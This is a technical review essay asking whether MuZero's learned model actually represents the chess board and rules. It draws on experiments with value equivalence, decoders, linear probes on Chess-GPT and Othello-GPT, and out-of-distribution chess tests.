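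A longer search also tests a model more severely. The search favours lines with high estimated values, and some estimates are high only because the model is wrong. Trying more lines makes it more likely that the search will find such an error and choose a move because of it. If a model were accurate only for short, familiar continuations, an engine using it should therefore get weaker relative to one using a perfect simulator as thinking time increases.

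MuZero trained on Atari games with 50 simulations per search. When it was given longer searches after training, its scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations and fell slightly when searches were much longer. Schrittwieser and colleagues think the model was probably less accurate in Atari than in Go. MuZero also played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy without looking ahead. In Go, longer searches brought much larger gains throughout training, so the learned model added a good deal to what the policy could do alone.

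The experiment is limited evidence about chess because Schrittwieser and colleagues report no such test for chess, and Go may be easier to model. A typical Go move adds one stone and leaves the others where they are, and the model can often get the value about right even if it misplaces a stone. In chess, moving a piece by one square can turn a win into a loss, so a similar error can matter more.

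The comparison also measures playing strength, not the model's accuracy. MuZero was already slightly stronger than AlphaZero in Go at the usual search length, so better judgement of positions could have made up for some mistakes in tracking them. And because the search spends most of its time on moves that the policy rates highly, the result does not show how well the model handles moves that a strong player would not consider. The result is good evidence that MuZero's model supports real look-ahead in Go, but probes are needed to test whether the hidden states contain a representation of the board.

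### Agents that can pursue many goals

A more general argument starts from what a program can do and assumes nothing about how it works inside. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment behaves. If the theorem applied to MuZero, it would be the strongest possible support for the view, because it would show that a program can't play well without learning the rules.

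The theorem concerns agents that receive a goal along with the state of the environment. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state, taking a certain action there and then coming back. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. The agent's failure rate δ is an upper bound on how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ = 0.1, the agent achieves every goal at least 90% as often as any agent could.

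Richens and colleagues show how to work out the rules of the environment from the agent's choices alone. Suppose an action leads to some outcome with an unknown probability *P*. They give the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can try the action 25 times and get the outcome at most *k* times, or try it 25 times and get the outcome more than *k* times. Its first action commits it to one of these, so a competent agent picks whichever is more likely to succeed. By raising *k* and noting where the agent switches, an observer can estimate *P*. If *P* is 0.5, a perfect agent switches at *k* = 12 or 13, and dividing by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52.

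For an agent that can handle goals of depth *n*, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Twenty-five attempts correspond to a depth of 51. With *P* = 0.5 and no failures, the bound is √(0.5 / 50) = 0.1. The bound shrinks as the agent can handle deeper goals. It is zero when *P* is 0 or 1, so an observer could exactly recover the rules of a game that involves no chance.

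Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents they trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the transitions with a low average error. However, they also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal even when nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

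Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the original assumptions, that the agent never chooses at random and that it sees the full state. For agents that randomise, the failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would already do at least half as well as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough, each offering a choice between just two sequences.

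### Why the theorem does not cover MuZero at chess

MuZero's only goal in chess is to win, and its input has no place for another. Nobody can ask it to bring a knight to g6 and back 25 times, or to choose between two such tasks, so the method of Richens and colleagues cannot be applied to it. They would class winning as a goal of depth 1, because it requires only that the game eventually reach a won position. Their error bound divides by *n* − 1, where *n* is the goal's depth, so it places no limit on the error at depth 1.

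Winning a game of chess involves many smaller aims, such as trapping a piece or promoting a pawn, but MuZero's choices among them always serve the same final result. These choices show which move it rates highest, and a program could rate moves correctly while merging positions that differ in ways irrelevant to winning, as the model in the four-state game does. Playing well from an enormous variety of positions does require a demanding kind of generality, but the theorem assumes a different kind, and Cifuentes's version still needs an agent that accepts many different goals.

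Both versions of the theorem also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is not true in chess. Captured pieces do not return to the board and pawns never move backwards, so most positions cannot recur once the game has moved on. The proof relies on the agent returning to the same state again and again, but repetition in chess can end the game in a draw. Treating the start of a new game as one more transition would partly fix this, because any position that can arise from the starting position could then arise again, but it would not give MuZero a second goal.

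Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that an agent's choices across many goals contain enough information to reconstruct the environment. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that it does not show whether the agent uses this information to plan. For MuZero, it would not show whether the knowledge is in the dynamics function or in the policy.

The theorem and the theory of value equivalence nevertheless agree that an agent needs a more complete model when it has to pursue more goals. In the four-state game, an agent whose only goal is to win can treat boards A and B as the same. An agent that must reach A when asked for A and B when asked for B has to know which move leads to which board, and an observer could learn this by watching it play. A version of MuZero that trained on many objectives, with the current objective as part of its input, would face similar pressure to keep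 track of the whole board.

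## The view that MuZero learns to judge familiar play, not the game

MuZero's dynamics function trains only on moves that MuZero itself played. If a chess player has 30 legal moves at every turn, about 24 million different lines of five moves can follow a position, but the network trains on only the one in the stored game. It might generalise correctly to the rest. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it does in three simpler environments and found that the model became less accurate the further a line of play departed from what MuZero would choose.

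If the same is true of chess, MuZero has learned how games between players like itself tend to turn out, but much less about other games the rules allow. It could still play superbly as long as its search stayed among familiar lines.

### How accurate the learned model is

All three environments have a single player. In Cart Pole the player moves a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, in Lunar Lander the player fires engines to land a spacecraft, and in the Atari game Breakout the player uses a bat to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents each for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 for Breakout, and saved copies of each agent at several stages of training. The effects of actions were not random, so every sequence of actions had one true outcome to compare with the model's prediction.

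The comparison uses rewards, which in these environments can arrive throughout play. For a given state and a sequence of *n* actions,

value prediction error = | (*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹*r*ₙ) − (*u*₁ + γ*u*₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹*u*ₙ) |

Here *r* stands for the real rewards and *u* for the rewards that the dynamics function predicts as it unrolls the same actions. Cart Pole gives a reward of 1 for each step that the pole stays up. If the pole falls and a sequence of four pushes brings a total reward of 2, but the model predicts 4, the error is 2 (leaving out the discount γ).

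To get the error for a whole policy, He and colleagues average the signed differences over the sequences the policy would choose, then take the absolute value. Overestimates and underestimates can therefore cancel, so the test is fairly lenient. It is also close to what value equivalence requires, since a value-equivalent model only has to get the average right.

The models were not fully value-equivalent even for MuZero's own policy, which had produced their training data. Their errors were close to zero over the shortest horizons but grew with each further imagined step, even within the unroll length used in training, which was ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout.

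He and colleagues then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two environments, by how likely MuZero was to choose it. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences in all three environments and throughout training, and the pattern seemed to become clearer as training went on. They suggest this is because the policy had become more predictable. If so, more training may not fix the problem, because a stronger player produces fewer examples of bad play to learn from.

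He and colleagues also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate about the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies that the same agents learned later. Such errors limit search, which cannot find a better way to play if the model underestimates it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn different rewards. When they repeated the comparison over 50 steps, the errors were much larger in all three environments, and the mismatch between models and policies from different stages was clearer.

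These results may not apply to chess, partly because the networks were much smaller. The hidden state had 8 numbers in Cart Pole and 10 in Lunar Lander, compared with 16,384 in MuZero's chess network, and the agents saw far less varied play. A larger network with more data might generalise better. But these networks did not reliably apply what they learned from good play to bad play, even though the physics of a falling pole is the same in both and much simpler than chess.

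### Imagined and observed states drift apart

Some of the error may come from a mismatch inside the network. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The true state is the car's position and speed. They limited MuZero's hidden state to four numbers so that they could plot most of it.

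The hidden states largely preserved position and speed, although training didn't explicitly require this. The network had distorted the original layout so that states only a few actions apart lay close together. This supports the view of MuZero's designers that training on values can recover the structure of the environment.

De Vries and colleagues then traced one successful run through the network, first by applying the representation function *h* to every real observation, and then by applying *h* only to the first observation and using the dynamics function *g* for every later step. The two paths passed through quite different regions of the latent space, although one would expect them to coincide because they describe the same run. Repeated experiments gave the same result.

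In chess, this would mean that the hidden state after an imagined knight move to g6 need not resemble the one that *h* returns once the knight really is on g6. The prediction function *f* can learn to make predictions from both, so the difference is not an error in itself. But what *f* learns from real boards may then help little with imagined ones, and *f* is trained on imagined positions only from moves that MuZero played.

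Two additions to the loss brought the predicted and observed paths closer together. One penalises the distance between their hidden states, much as EfficientZero does. The other trains an extra network to reconstruct the real observation from the predicted hidden state. Both helped MuZero learn MountainCar faster but did not improve its final score, and neither consistently helped in Cart Pole.

The drift did less harm than one might expect from the plots. De Vries and colleagues "blindfolded" their agents by showing them the real environment only once every so many steps, so they had to act on imagined states in between. Every version still solved MountainCar with ten steps between observations, although training unrolled the model for only three. One of the versions with the added distance penalty kept solving it with gaps of up to 200 steps. These results come from a single run of each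 version. The agents were also following their own policies, the condition in which He and colleagues found the model most accurate.

### Search without the policy

Jinke He and colleagues tested what happens when MuZero's search leaves familiar play. They replaced the learned policy with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability. They also removed the value network and scored the end of each line by continuing with random actions inside the model. The outcome then depended almost entirely on the model. For comparison, they ran the same search with the true environment.

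In Cart Pole, unguided search in the learned model worked to some degree, but it needed more simulations than search in the true model and scored lower. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. Removing the policy hurt performance more in the learned model than in the true one in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, which suggests that the learned model's errors caused the poor results. This was not the case in Breakout, so the failure there is weaker evidence about the model.

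When He and colleagues let the policy guide the search again, search in the learned model did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the improvement was much smaller than with search in the true model. In Breakout, search in the learned model never did better than the policy alone.

Their explanation is that the policy keeps the search on lines where the model is accurate. The policy learns to match MuZero's own choices, which also supply the model's training data, so the model best predicts the lines that the policy favours. To check this, they measured the model's error along the lines that the search tried in Cart Pole, early in training. The error was smaller when the learned policy guided the search than when the uniform prior did.

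In chess, the policy can effectively exclude a legal move from the search. A move's score is *Q* + *P* × *C* × √*T* / (1 + *N*), and *C* × √*T* is about 36 near the end of an 800-simulation search. An untried move has *Q* = 0 and *N* = 0, so its score is about 36 × *P*. If the policy gives it a probability of 0.001, its score is about 0.04, and the search will almost certainly never try it. Under a uniform prior over 30 legal moves, its score would be about 1.2, above the maximum *Q* of 1, so the search would try every move.

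AlphaZero uses the same formula, but its rule program computes the correct position after any move. A misleading policy can waste AlphaZero's search time or make it miss a good move, but every position the search reaches still follows from the rules. In MuZero, the policy also limits how often the search relies on the model's predictions about unfamiliar moves.

The policy also guards against errors in the value estimates. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) replaced MuZero's usual search with a breadth-first search, which ignores the policy and tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Performance fell sharply, even when the search used the true simulator and so always predicted the result of an action correctly. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, for example, the player has five possible actions, so five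 simulations are enough to try each one once and pick the one with the highest value. This did much worse than following the policy without any search.

The simulator was exact, so only the value predictions can explain that failure. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that these predictions tend to be wrong after actions to which the policy assigns a low probability. AlphaZero probably shares this weakness to some extent, since its value network also learns from its own games. If MuZero evaluates unfamiliar positions badly, that is therefore not good evidence that it has failed to learn the rules. The test by Jinke He and colleagues is more informative on that point because it leaves out the value network.

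The danger is greatest when a program cannot test its choices in play. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model*, studied MuZero Unplugged, which learns from a fixed record of past play. They argue that its tree search reaches states outside the record, where predictions of state, reward and value become unreliable and the errors build up with depth. Their alternative looks only one step ahead and adds a penalty that keeps the policy close to the better actions in the record. On Atari games it reached a normalised score of 194%, against 151% for MuZero Unplugged.

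Ordinary MuZero can partly correct its model's errors through play. If the model wrongly makes a move look good, MuZero tends to play it, lose some games with it, and learn from the results. But if the model wrongly makes a good move look bad, MuZero rarely plays it, and the error can persist. MuZero adds noise at the root of its search during training, which gives such moves some chance of being played, but errors of this kind should still survive more often.

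### How much the model adds during play

A model that is accurate only near familiar play might be very useful during training but add little afterwards. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by separating three uses of search: producing the policy targets for training, choosing actions in the training games, and choosing actions after training. They measured performance on a scale from 0 (an untrained network) to 100 (full MuZero) and took the median over eight tasks.

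A version that looked one step ahead for its training targets and otherwise acted from the policy scored 46.7. Using the full tree search for the targets raised this to 68.5, and using it to choose actions in the training games, but not for the targets, gave 66.7. With both uses in training, but no search afterwards, the score was 90.3. Search during play therefore accounted for less than a tenth of the final score on the median task, but its contribution varied a great deal:

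| Task | With search during play | Policy alone | Policy alone, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (balancing a double pendulum) | 620 | 203 | 32.6 |
| Go on a 9×9 board (games won) | 72% | 40% | 55.5 |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 788 | 692 | 87.7 |
| Sokoban (puzzles solved) | 97% | 85% | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pacman | 45,347 | 41,960 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah (running) | 886 | 840 | 94.8 |
| Minipacman | 310 | 300 | 96.8 |
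| Hero | 29,917 | 29,970 | 100.3 |

In Go, the closest of these tasks to chess, the opponent was Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur. The policy won 40% of its games alone and 72% with search. In most of the other tasks, the trained policy did nearly as well without search as with it.

The small gains in those tasks are not good evidence that the models were bad. Hamrick and colleagues also gave the trained agents the true simulator in an experiment that left out Go, and the median score rose by only about two points, even with 625 simulations per action. With the learned model, the median score at 625 simulations was 4.7 points lower than at the usual search length, perhaps because errors built up. Since even the true simulator helped little, the tasks seem to need little look-ahead, and Hamrick and colleagues suggest the same is true of many popular test environments. This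 also weakens the case for applying He and colleagues' results to chess, since those results come from the same kind of environment.

In unfamiliar settings, however, search worked less well with the learned model than with the true simulator. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents for Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pacman, on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then tested them on new ones. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, and then scores dropped sharply. With the true simulator, search helped more, and scores did not start to fall until 3,125 simulations. Even so, no amount of search brought the agents close to the scores of agents trained on the new kind of maze, because their policies and values had not been trained on it either.

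*Muesli* (2021) is a more radical test of whether a learned model has to support deep search. Its program trains a model much like MuZero's as an additional task for the network but chooses actions directly from the policy. The program's median Atari score was 1,041% of a human tester's, against 1,047% for MuZero in the same comparison. Both had much less training than the MuZero that scored 2,041%. Most of the benefit of learning a model in Atari therefore does not depend on using it for deep search.

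He and colleagues offer a related explanation of MuZero's success, speculating that the model helps mainly by giving the network a richer way to compute values and policies, and less as a simulator for discovering better play. The network still needs a good training signal, however. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training in Ms. Pacman with a standard method that uses neither a model nor search, it learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score.

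The results in Go were again different. Without search, Muesli won about 75% of its games against Pachi on the 9×9 board, but it was weaker than a program that trained and played with tree search. Adding search only during play closed part of the gap. The learned model therefore contributed something during play that the policy had not learned, which is consistent with the gains from much longer searches that MuZero's designers found on the full-sized board.

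### What remains undecided for chess

None of these studies tested MuZero at chess, and He and colleagues' main measurement would need changes to work there. It adds up predicted rewards, but MuZero is not trained to predict rewards in chess. A chess version could instead compare the value *f* gives after *g* has simulated a line with the value *f* gives when *h* receives the real board at the end of that line. A large difference would show that the model had lost information that affects the evaluation.

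To be fair in chess, the test with a uniform prior would also have to restrict the search to legal moves. In Cart Pole, both pushes are always allowed, but MuZero's chess policy covers thousands of combinations of starting square, destination and promotion, and only a few dozen are legal in a typical position. If all of them had the same probability, the search would spend nearly all its time on illegal moves, about which training provided no information. It would fail even if the model handled every legal move perfectly.

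Results may be better in chess than in the control tasks because the network is far larger and self-play supplies millions of varied games, some of which begin with moves that MuZero chose at random from its search. Evidence from other board games is also encouraging. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) found that errors grew less during unrolling in Go and Gomoku than in Atari, although they were larger for unfamiliar positions.

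Other chess networks provide evidence both for and against this view. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests networks trained to continue the move sequences of chess games, using an adversary that plays legal moves and tries to provoke an illegal reply. Networks trained on large collections of real games at first seemed surprisingly hard to defeat. The adversary succeeded significantly more often when games began with 20, 40 or 60 random legal moves, and its success increased as the positions became stranger. The networks had apparently looked sound because their own moves led towards familiar positions, which is what this view would predict for MuZero.

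By contrast, the network in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) chose legal moves at least 96% of the time in most of the unfamiliar set-ups that its designers tried. In one set of unfamiliar puzzles, it made illegal moves only in positions with a pinned piece (one that cannot move without exposing its own king), and in only 4 of 342 such cases. This network seems to have learned how the pieces move in a way that carries over to new positions.

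The two results may differ because the networks have different tasks. A network that is given only a list of moves has to keep track of the board itself, as MuZero's dynamics function does during a search. Choosing a legal move on a board that is already in the input is closer to what *h* and *f* do. If so, MuZero could judge an unusual position well when it appears on the real board and still make mistakes when it has to predict how such a position would arise.

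Those mistakes would matter most for surprising moves, such as the knight sacrifice on g6. If the policy gives the sacrifice a low probability, the search has to follow a line unlike those in most of the training games, and the dynamics function has to generalise well enough for *f* to evaluate the position as winning for White.

A direct test would use many positions where MuZero's policy rates the best move as unlikely. It would search each position twice with the same policy and value networks, once using the learned dynamics function and once using the rule program to supply the real board after each imagined move. If the search with the learned function found far fewer of the best moves, the learned model would be reliable mainly for familiar play. If it found nearly as many, the failures in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander would be weak evidence about chess.

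## Can the board and the rules be found in the hidden state?

Researchers can test the two views of MuZero's model by trying to read the board from its hidden state. If the model has kept everything that matters for play, a chess hidden state should contain nearly the whole board, and the board should stay accurate as the dynamics function simulates further moves. If the model has mainly learned how familiar games turn out, parts of the board should be missing, or the board should become inaccurate in unusual lines of play.

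### Turning hidden states back into boards

Guei and colleagues did this for 9×9 Go, for Gomoku and for three Atari games (Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong). In Gomoku, players take turns placing stones on a 15×15 board, and the first to get five in a row wins. The researchers added a decoder to MuZero, a network that takes a hidden state and produces a picture of the matching observation. They trained it together with the rest of MuZero by adding a term to the loss:

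loss = usual MuZero loss + λ × Σₖ [ difference between the decoded and the real observation after *k* moves ]

The sum covers the starting position and the five unrolled moves, and λ is the weight of the added term. This weight was 1 in the board games and 25 in Atari, where the pictures are harder to reproduce. The networks were much smaller than DeepMind's, with three blocks instead of 16 in the board games, and self-play used 16 simulations per move instead of 800.

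The decoder placed the stones accurately when the representation function *h* had just received a real board from a late training game. On boards from the earliest training games, which the finished program no longer reaches in its own play, the decoder showed several blurred stones in the wrong places.

In a harder test, Guei and colleagues gave the dynamics function *g* the moves of real games and decoded the hidden states after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 moves. The decoded Go and Gomoku boards were good after a few moves but blurred by 20. Some Gomoku stones were blurred even at 0 moves, probably because the board is larger. The decoded Atari pictures were worse and deteriorated faster, especially for small moving objects such as the ball in Pong.

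Guei and colleagues also ran *g* through whole games from the first move and plotted the decoded and real positions in two dimensions. The two paths stayed close together in Go and Gomoku. In Atari, the paths stayed close only when *g* started from a real screen five steps earlier. They conclude that in board games the dynamics network "effectively learns the game rules".

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. A two-dimensional plot compresses a position so much that two boards differing by one stone can land on almost the same point, and one stone can decide a game. Gomoku is also easy to track. Stones never move or leave the board, so *g* only has to add a stone at the point named in the move. Captures in Go are a better test, but the study doesn't report separate results for them. Chess is harder to track than Gomoku because every move changes at least two squares and captures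 are common.

In a Gomoku search tree, the boards decoded from the hidden states were accurate when the moves were legal. They became blurred when the search placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after one side had won, though the predicted values stayed accurate for several moves past the end of the game. Guei and colleagues attribute the blur to the model's unfamiliarity with such states.

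### Why a blurred board need not ruin the search

MuZero can play well with inaccurate hidden states because its search averages the values of many positions. Suppose the true value is 0.3 at each of four successive positions, and the model predicts 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. Every prediction is wrong, but their average is 0.3.

Guei and colleagues tested this by comparing the average value that *f* gives for unrolled hidden states with the average it gives for real boards. They averaged over 1, 15 and 30 positions, which match the typical depth of the search tree with 1, 400 and more than 10,000 simulations in the board games. In Go, the errors were much smaller for the longer averages than for single predictions. The errors in Gomoku followed a similar trend and levelled off at around 0.2. Averaging made no difference in Pong because the model's errors were consistently on the same side of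 the true value.

In theory, if the errors in the values average out to zero as the search grows, the search should still eventually settle on the best move. Longer searches improved play in Go and Gomoku, but scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the searches reached thousands of simulations.

The argument depends on the errors being unrelated, which is doubtful for the mistakes that matter most in chess. In the earlier example, White plays a knight to g6 and a black pawn captures it. If *g* stops representing that pawn correctly, every later position in the branch contains the same mistake, and averaging cannot remove it.

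### Did training put the board there?

Because the decoder and the rest of MuZero trained together, the hidden states may contain the board only because the added term pushed it into them. Ordinary MuZero has no such term. To see whether the decoder changed the program, Guei and colleagues also trained a version of each network without it:

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go (Elo) | 1,089 | 1,000 |
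| Gomoku (Elo) | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout (score) | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman (score) | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong (score) | 19.7 | 20.1 |

The decoder made no consistent difference to playing strength. The 89-point lead in Go is not good evidence of a benefit, because Go networks with other settings for the added terms ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend.

This comparison cannot show whether MuZero would represent the board without the decoder. Adding a decoder should have little effect on playing strength if ordinary MuZero already represents the board, or if it plays without a full board and the network has spare room to store one. The result is evidence only against the possibility that ordinary MuZero lacks a board and would play much better with one.

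The experiments with different values of λ are more informative. In Go, the decoded boards were clear even at λ = 0.1, a tenth of the usual weight. The only errors were misplaced stones in a *ko*, a situation in which two captures of single stones would repeat the position, and they appeared only when λ was below 1. In Breakout, the pictures were mostly wrong at λ = 15 and much better from 25 upwards. Training with a decoder therefore does not always put a good picture into the hidden state, and the Go board seems easy to decode from it. This suggests that much of the board would be in the hidden state even without the decoder. The evidence is weak, however, because a Go board is a far simpler picture than an Atari screen, and even a small added term affects the network over 60,000 training steps.

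A cleaner experiment would train MuZero without a decoder, freeze its network, and only then train a probe on the hidden states. Guei and colleagues did not read any boards from the networks they trained without decoders. The closest result is from MountainCar, where de Vries and colleagues found that the hidden states largely preserved the car's position and speed without being trained to do so. There appears to be no published study that applies a decoder or a probe to MuZero's hidden states in chess.

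### Networks that receive only lists of moves

Other networks give clearer evidence on whether a network can learn to represent the board without being trained to do so. Like MuZero's dynamics function, they receive moves but not the resulting boards. They learn to predict the next move in each list.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two such networks, usually called Chess-GPT, on the plain text of 16 million Lichess games, read one character at a time. The larger network has 16 layers and 50 million parameters. It made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against Stockfish's weakest setting, rated about 1300. By the 20th move, each of 100 sampled games differed from every game in the training data, so the network was not repeating memorized games.

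Karvonen then trained linear probes to classify each square as empty or as holding one of the 12 kinds of piece. On new games they were right for 99.6% of squares, or about one wrong square for every four boards. The same probes on a network with random weights were right for 74.7%, because many squares are easy to guess. The difference of about 25 percentage points comes from what the network learned.

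To test whether the network uses this board, Karvonen edited its internal numbers to delete the piece it was about to move, leaving the list of moves unchanged. The network then sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on a board without that piece from about 41% to 92%. The share was low without the edit mostly because the network kept moving that piece.

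Part of that gain could come from just suppressing one move, since most moves by other pieces are legal on both boards. But the edit also lowered the share of moves that were legal on the original board from 99.9% to 85.4%. Since 14.6% of the moves were illegal on the original board and only 8% were illegal on the edited one, at least 6.6% must have been legal only with the piece gone, such as a queen move to the square the piece had occupied. The edit therefore changed the position from which the network chose its moves, although it also made the network's record of other pawns less clear.

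The earlier and better-known case is Othello-GPT. In Othello, players place discs on an 8×8 board, and a move flips any line of enemy discs that it traps, so the colour of a square can change many times. The list of moves gives only where each disc was placed. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as a transformer with 25 million adjustable numbers that learned from random legal games and makes legal moves more than 99% of the time. The network's designers used probes to recover the board from its hidden state. When they edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited version.

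Those first probes were nonlinear, however, so *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats their success with caution. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the sceptical view that a probe may be able to decode the board from a network's tangled internal numbers even if the network has no explicit representation of it. Later researchers largely answered this objection by labelling discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, which allowed linear probes to find the board. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, reports nearly perfect edits using the directions that linear probes find. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the result to other designs by training seven different language models on Othello and recovering the board layout with up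 to 99% accuracy.

### When the network has a board and does not use it

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, which tried to provoke illegal moves from chess networks, also contains evidence against the usual reading of board probes, that the network chooses its moves from the board the probe finds. One adversary picked whichever legal move made the probe's board least accurate. If the network chose its moves from that board, this should have caused many illegal replies. Instead it was one of the weaker attacks, and sometimes caused fewer illegal replies than letting the network choose the adversary's moves as well.

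When the attack did succeed, errors in the board that the probe read usually didn't explain the illegal move. For the standard network trained on 16 million Lichess games, only 19% of the illegal moves would have been legal on that board. The rest were illegal on it too, but the network still made them.

The two studies probed different layers, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Chess-GPT. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* reads the board from the last layer, where the network has nearly finished choosing its move. Karvonen edited earlier layers. In the smaller network, which has eight layers, the success rate of editing a single layer rose from 8% at the first layer to 86% at the fifth, then fell to 43% at the last. The network probably relies on the board representation in its middle layers and carries a copy to the last layer, where changing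 it has less effect.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* trained some of its networks with a board probe, so that they learned to predict moves and represent the board together. This hardly improved their resistance to attack. The paper also calculated how the last layer's numbers would have to change to improve each task, and found that the two directions were almost completely unrelated. Training had put an accurate board in a part of the network that had little to do with its moves. The same could be true of a MuZero with a decoder, which would explain why the decoder did not affect its playing strength.

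The missing experiment is therefore to edit the hidden state of a MuZero trained on chess. One could remove the black pawn on g6 from a hidden state, apply *f*, and check whether the policy and value match those for the position without the pawn.

### A complete board, or enough of one

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied how networks that could already predict Othello moves learn a new task. They trained the networks further on small sets of examples in which every board had a random label of 0 or 1. Different move orders can lead to the same board, so a network that organises its knowledge by board should give those move lists the same label. It should also tend to give different boards different labels.

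The trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, where 1 is perfect, while an untrained network of the same design scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the untrained network 0.84. Learning to predict moves had not led the transformer to use the board as the basis for a new task.

Vafa and colleagues then trained a network to output the whole board. The predicted board often contained errors, but its legal moves frequently matched those on the true board. They conclude that the network often recovers "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves. The networks also tended to treat different boards alike when they allowed the same moves.

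These results can be consistent with the accurate probes. If a probe is right for 99% of squares and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right only about half the time. The errors may also fall mainly on squares that do not affect the next move. This resembles how positions are merged in the theory of value equivalence, except that these networks merge boards with the same legal moves. MuZero has to predict values and policies, which differ between many positions with the same legal moves, so its hidden states should leave out less of the board.

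Othello-GPT also appears to work out the board using a large collection of local rules of thumb. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier research that found this "bag of heuristics" inside the network. One unit, for example, responds when a disc has just been placed on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. It also applies only to those squares, so the same pattern elsewhere on the board needs another rule.

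Such rules together can still produce an accurate board, so this finding does not show that Othello-GPT lacks a model of the position. But it explains how a network can be right almost all the time and still fail on rare combinations.

MuZero's design should reduce the need for rules that work only in one part of the board. Its layers apply the same weights at every square, so a pattern learned in one corner carries over to others. The dynamics function also starts from the previous hidden state and only has to update it, whereas a transformer has to reconstruct the current board from the whole list of moves in a fixed number of layers. Vafa and colleagues found that networks that carry a state forward from step to step did better than a transformer at the simple task of tracking a position along a line of five places, but had no consistent advantage in Othello. *Chess-World-Model* (2026)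 provides 10 million chess games for comparing how well different designs track the exact board, and a network built like MuZero's dynamics function would be a good design to include.

### Unusual positions and changed rules

A network that has learned how the pieces move should be able to apply that knowledge to positions unlike any in its training. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* tests this with a transformer of 270 million adjustable numbers that learned to predict Stockfish's chosen move from the current board. Its designers removed from the training data every board with more pieces of one type than a side starts with, such as three white queens, and every board where a side had two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on these and stranger positions, without filtering out illegal moves:

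| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97% | 30% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 98% | 31% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96% | 23% |
| 3–15 white knights and 2–4 white rooks | 90% | 2% |

Legality declined much less than the quality of the moves. The last column exaggerates the decline in quality, because a starting position has many good moves and the network may prefer another one. In puzzles with only one good move, its agreement with Stockfish fell only from 70.5% to 67.7% in unfamiliar kinds of positions. But it failed on the positions crowded with knights, even though it usually moved the knights correctly.

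Results were similar in whole games. The network ranked between the third- and fourth-weakest settings of Stockfish in ordinary chess, but between the two weakest in Chess960, which has the same rules apart from the shuffled back row. Its rating against people and programs on Lichess was almost the same in both games, perhaps because human players also rely on openings they have memorised.

Horde also changes the object of the game. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network still made legal moves 96% of the time but finished last in its tournament, with 107 wins in 500 games. It won more often as Black than as White, which the researchers present as a sign of adaptation. But capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too, so the network could win some games as Black by playing as it would in ordinary chess.

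In chess, then, a network's knowledge of how pieces move can generalise further than its judgement of who is better. This is evidence against a simple version of the view that such networks learn only familiar play, though it partly fits that view because the judgement did depend on familiarity. Chess-GPT also plays worse from unfamiliar positions. Karvonen found that the larger network's win rate fell from 70% to 17% when games began with 20 random moves, although a good part of the fall seems to come from the network imitating weak players.

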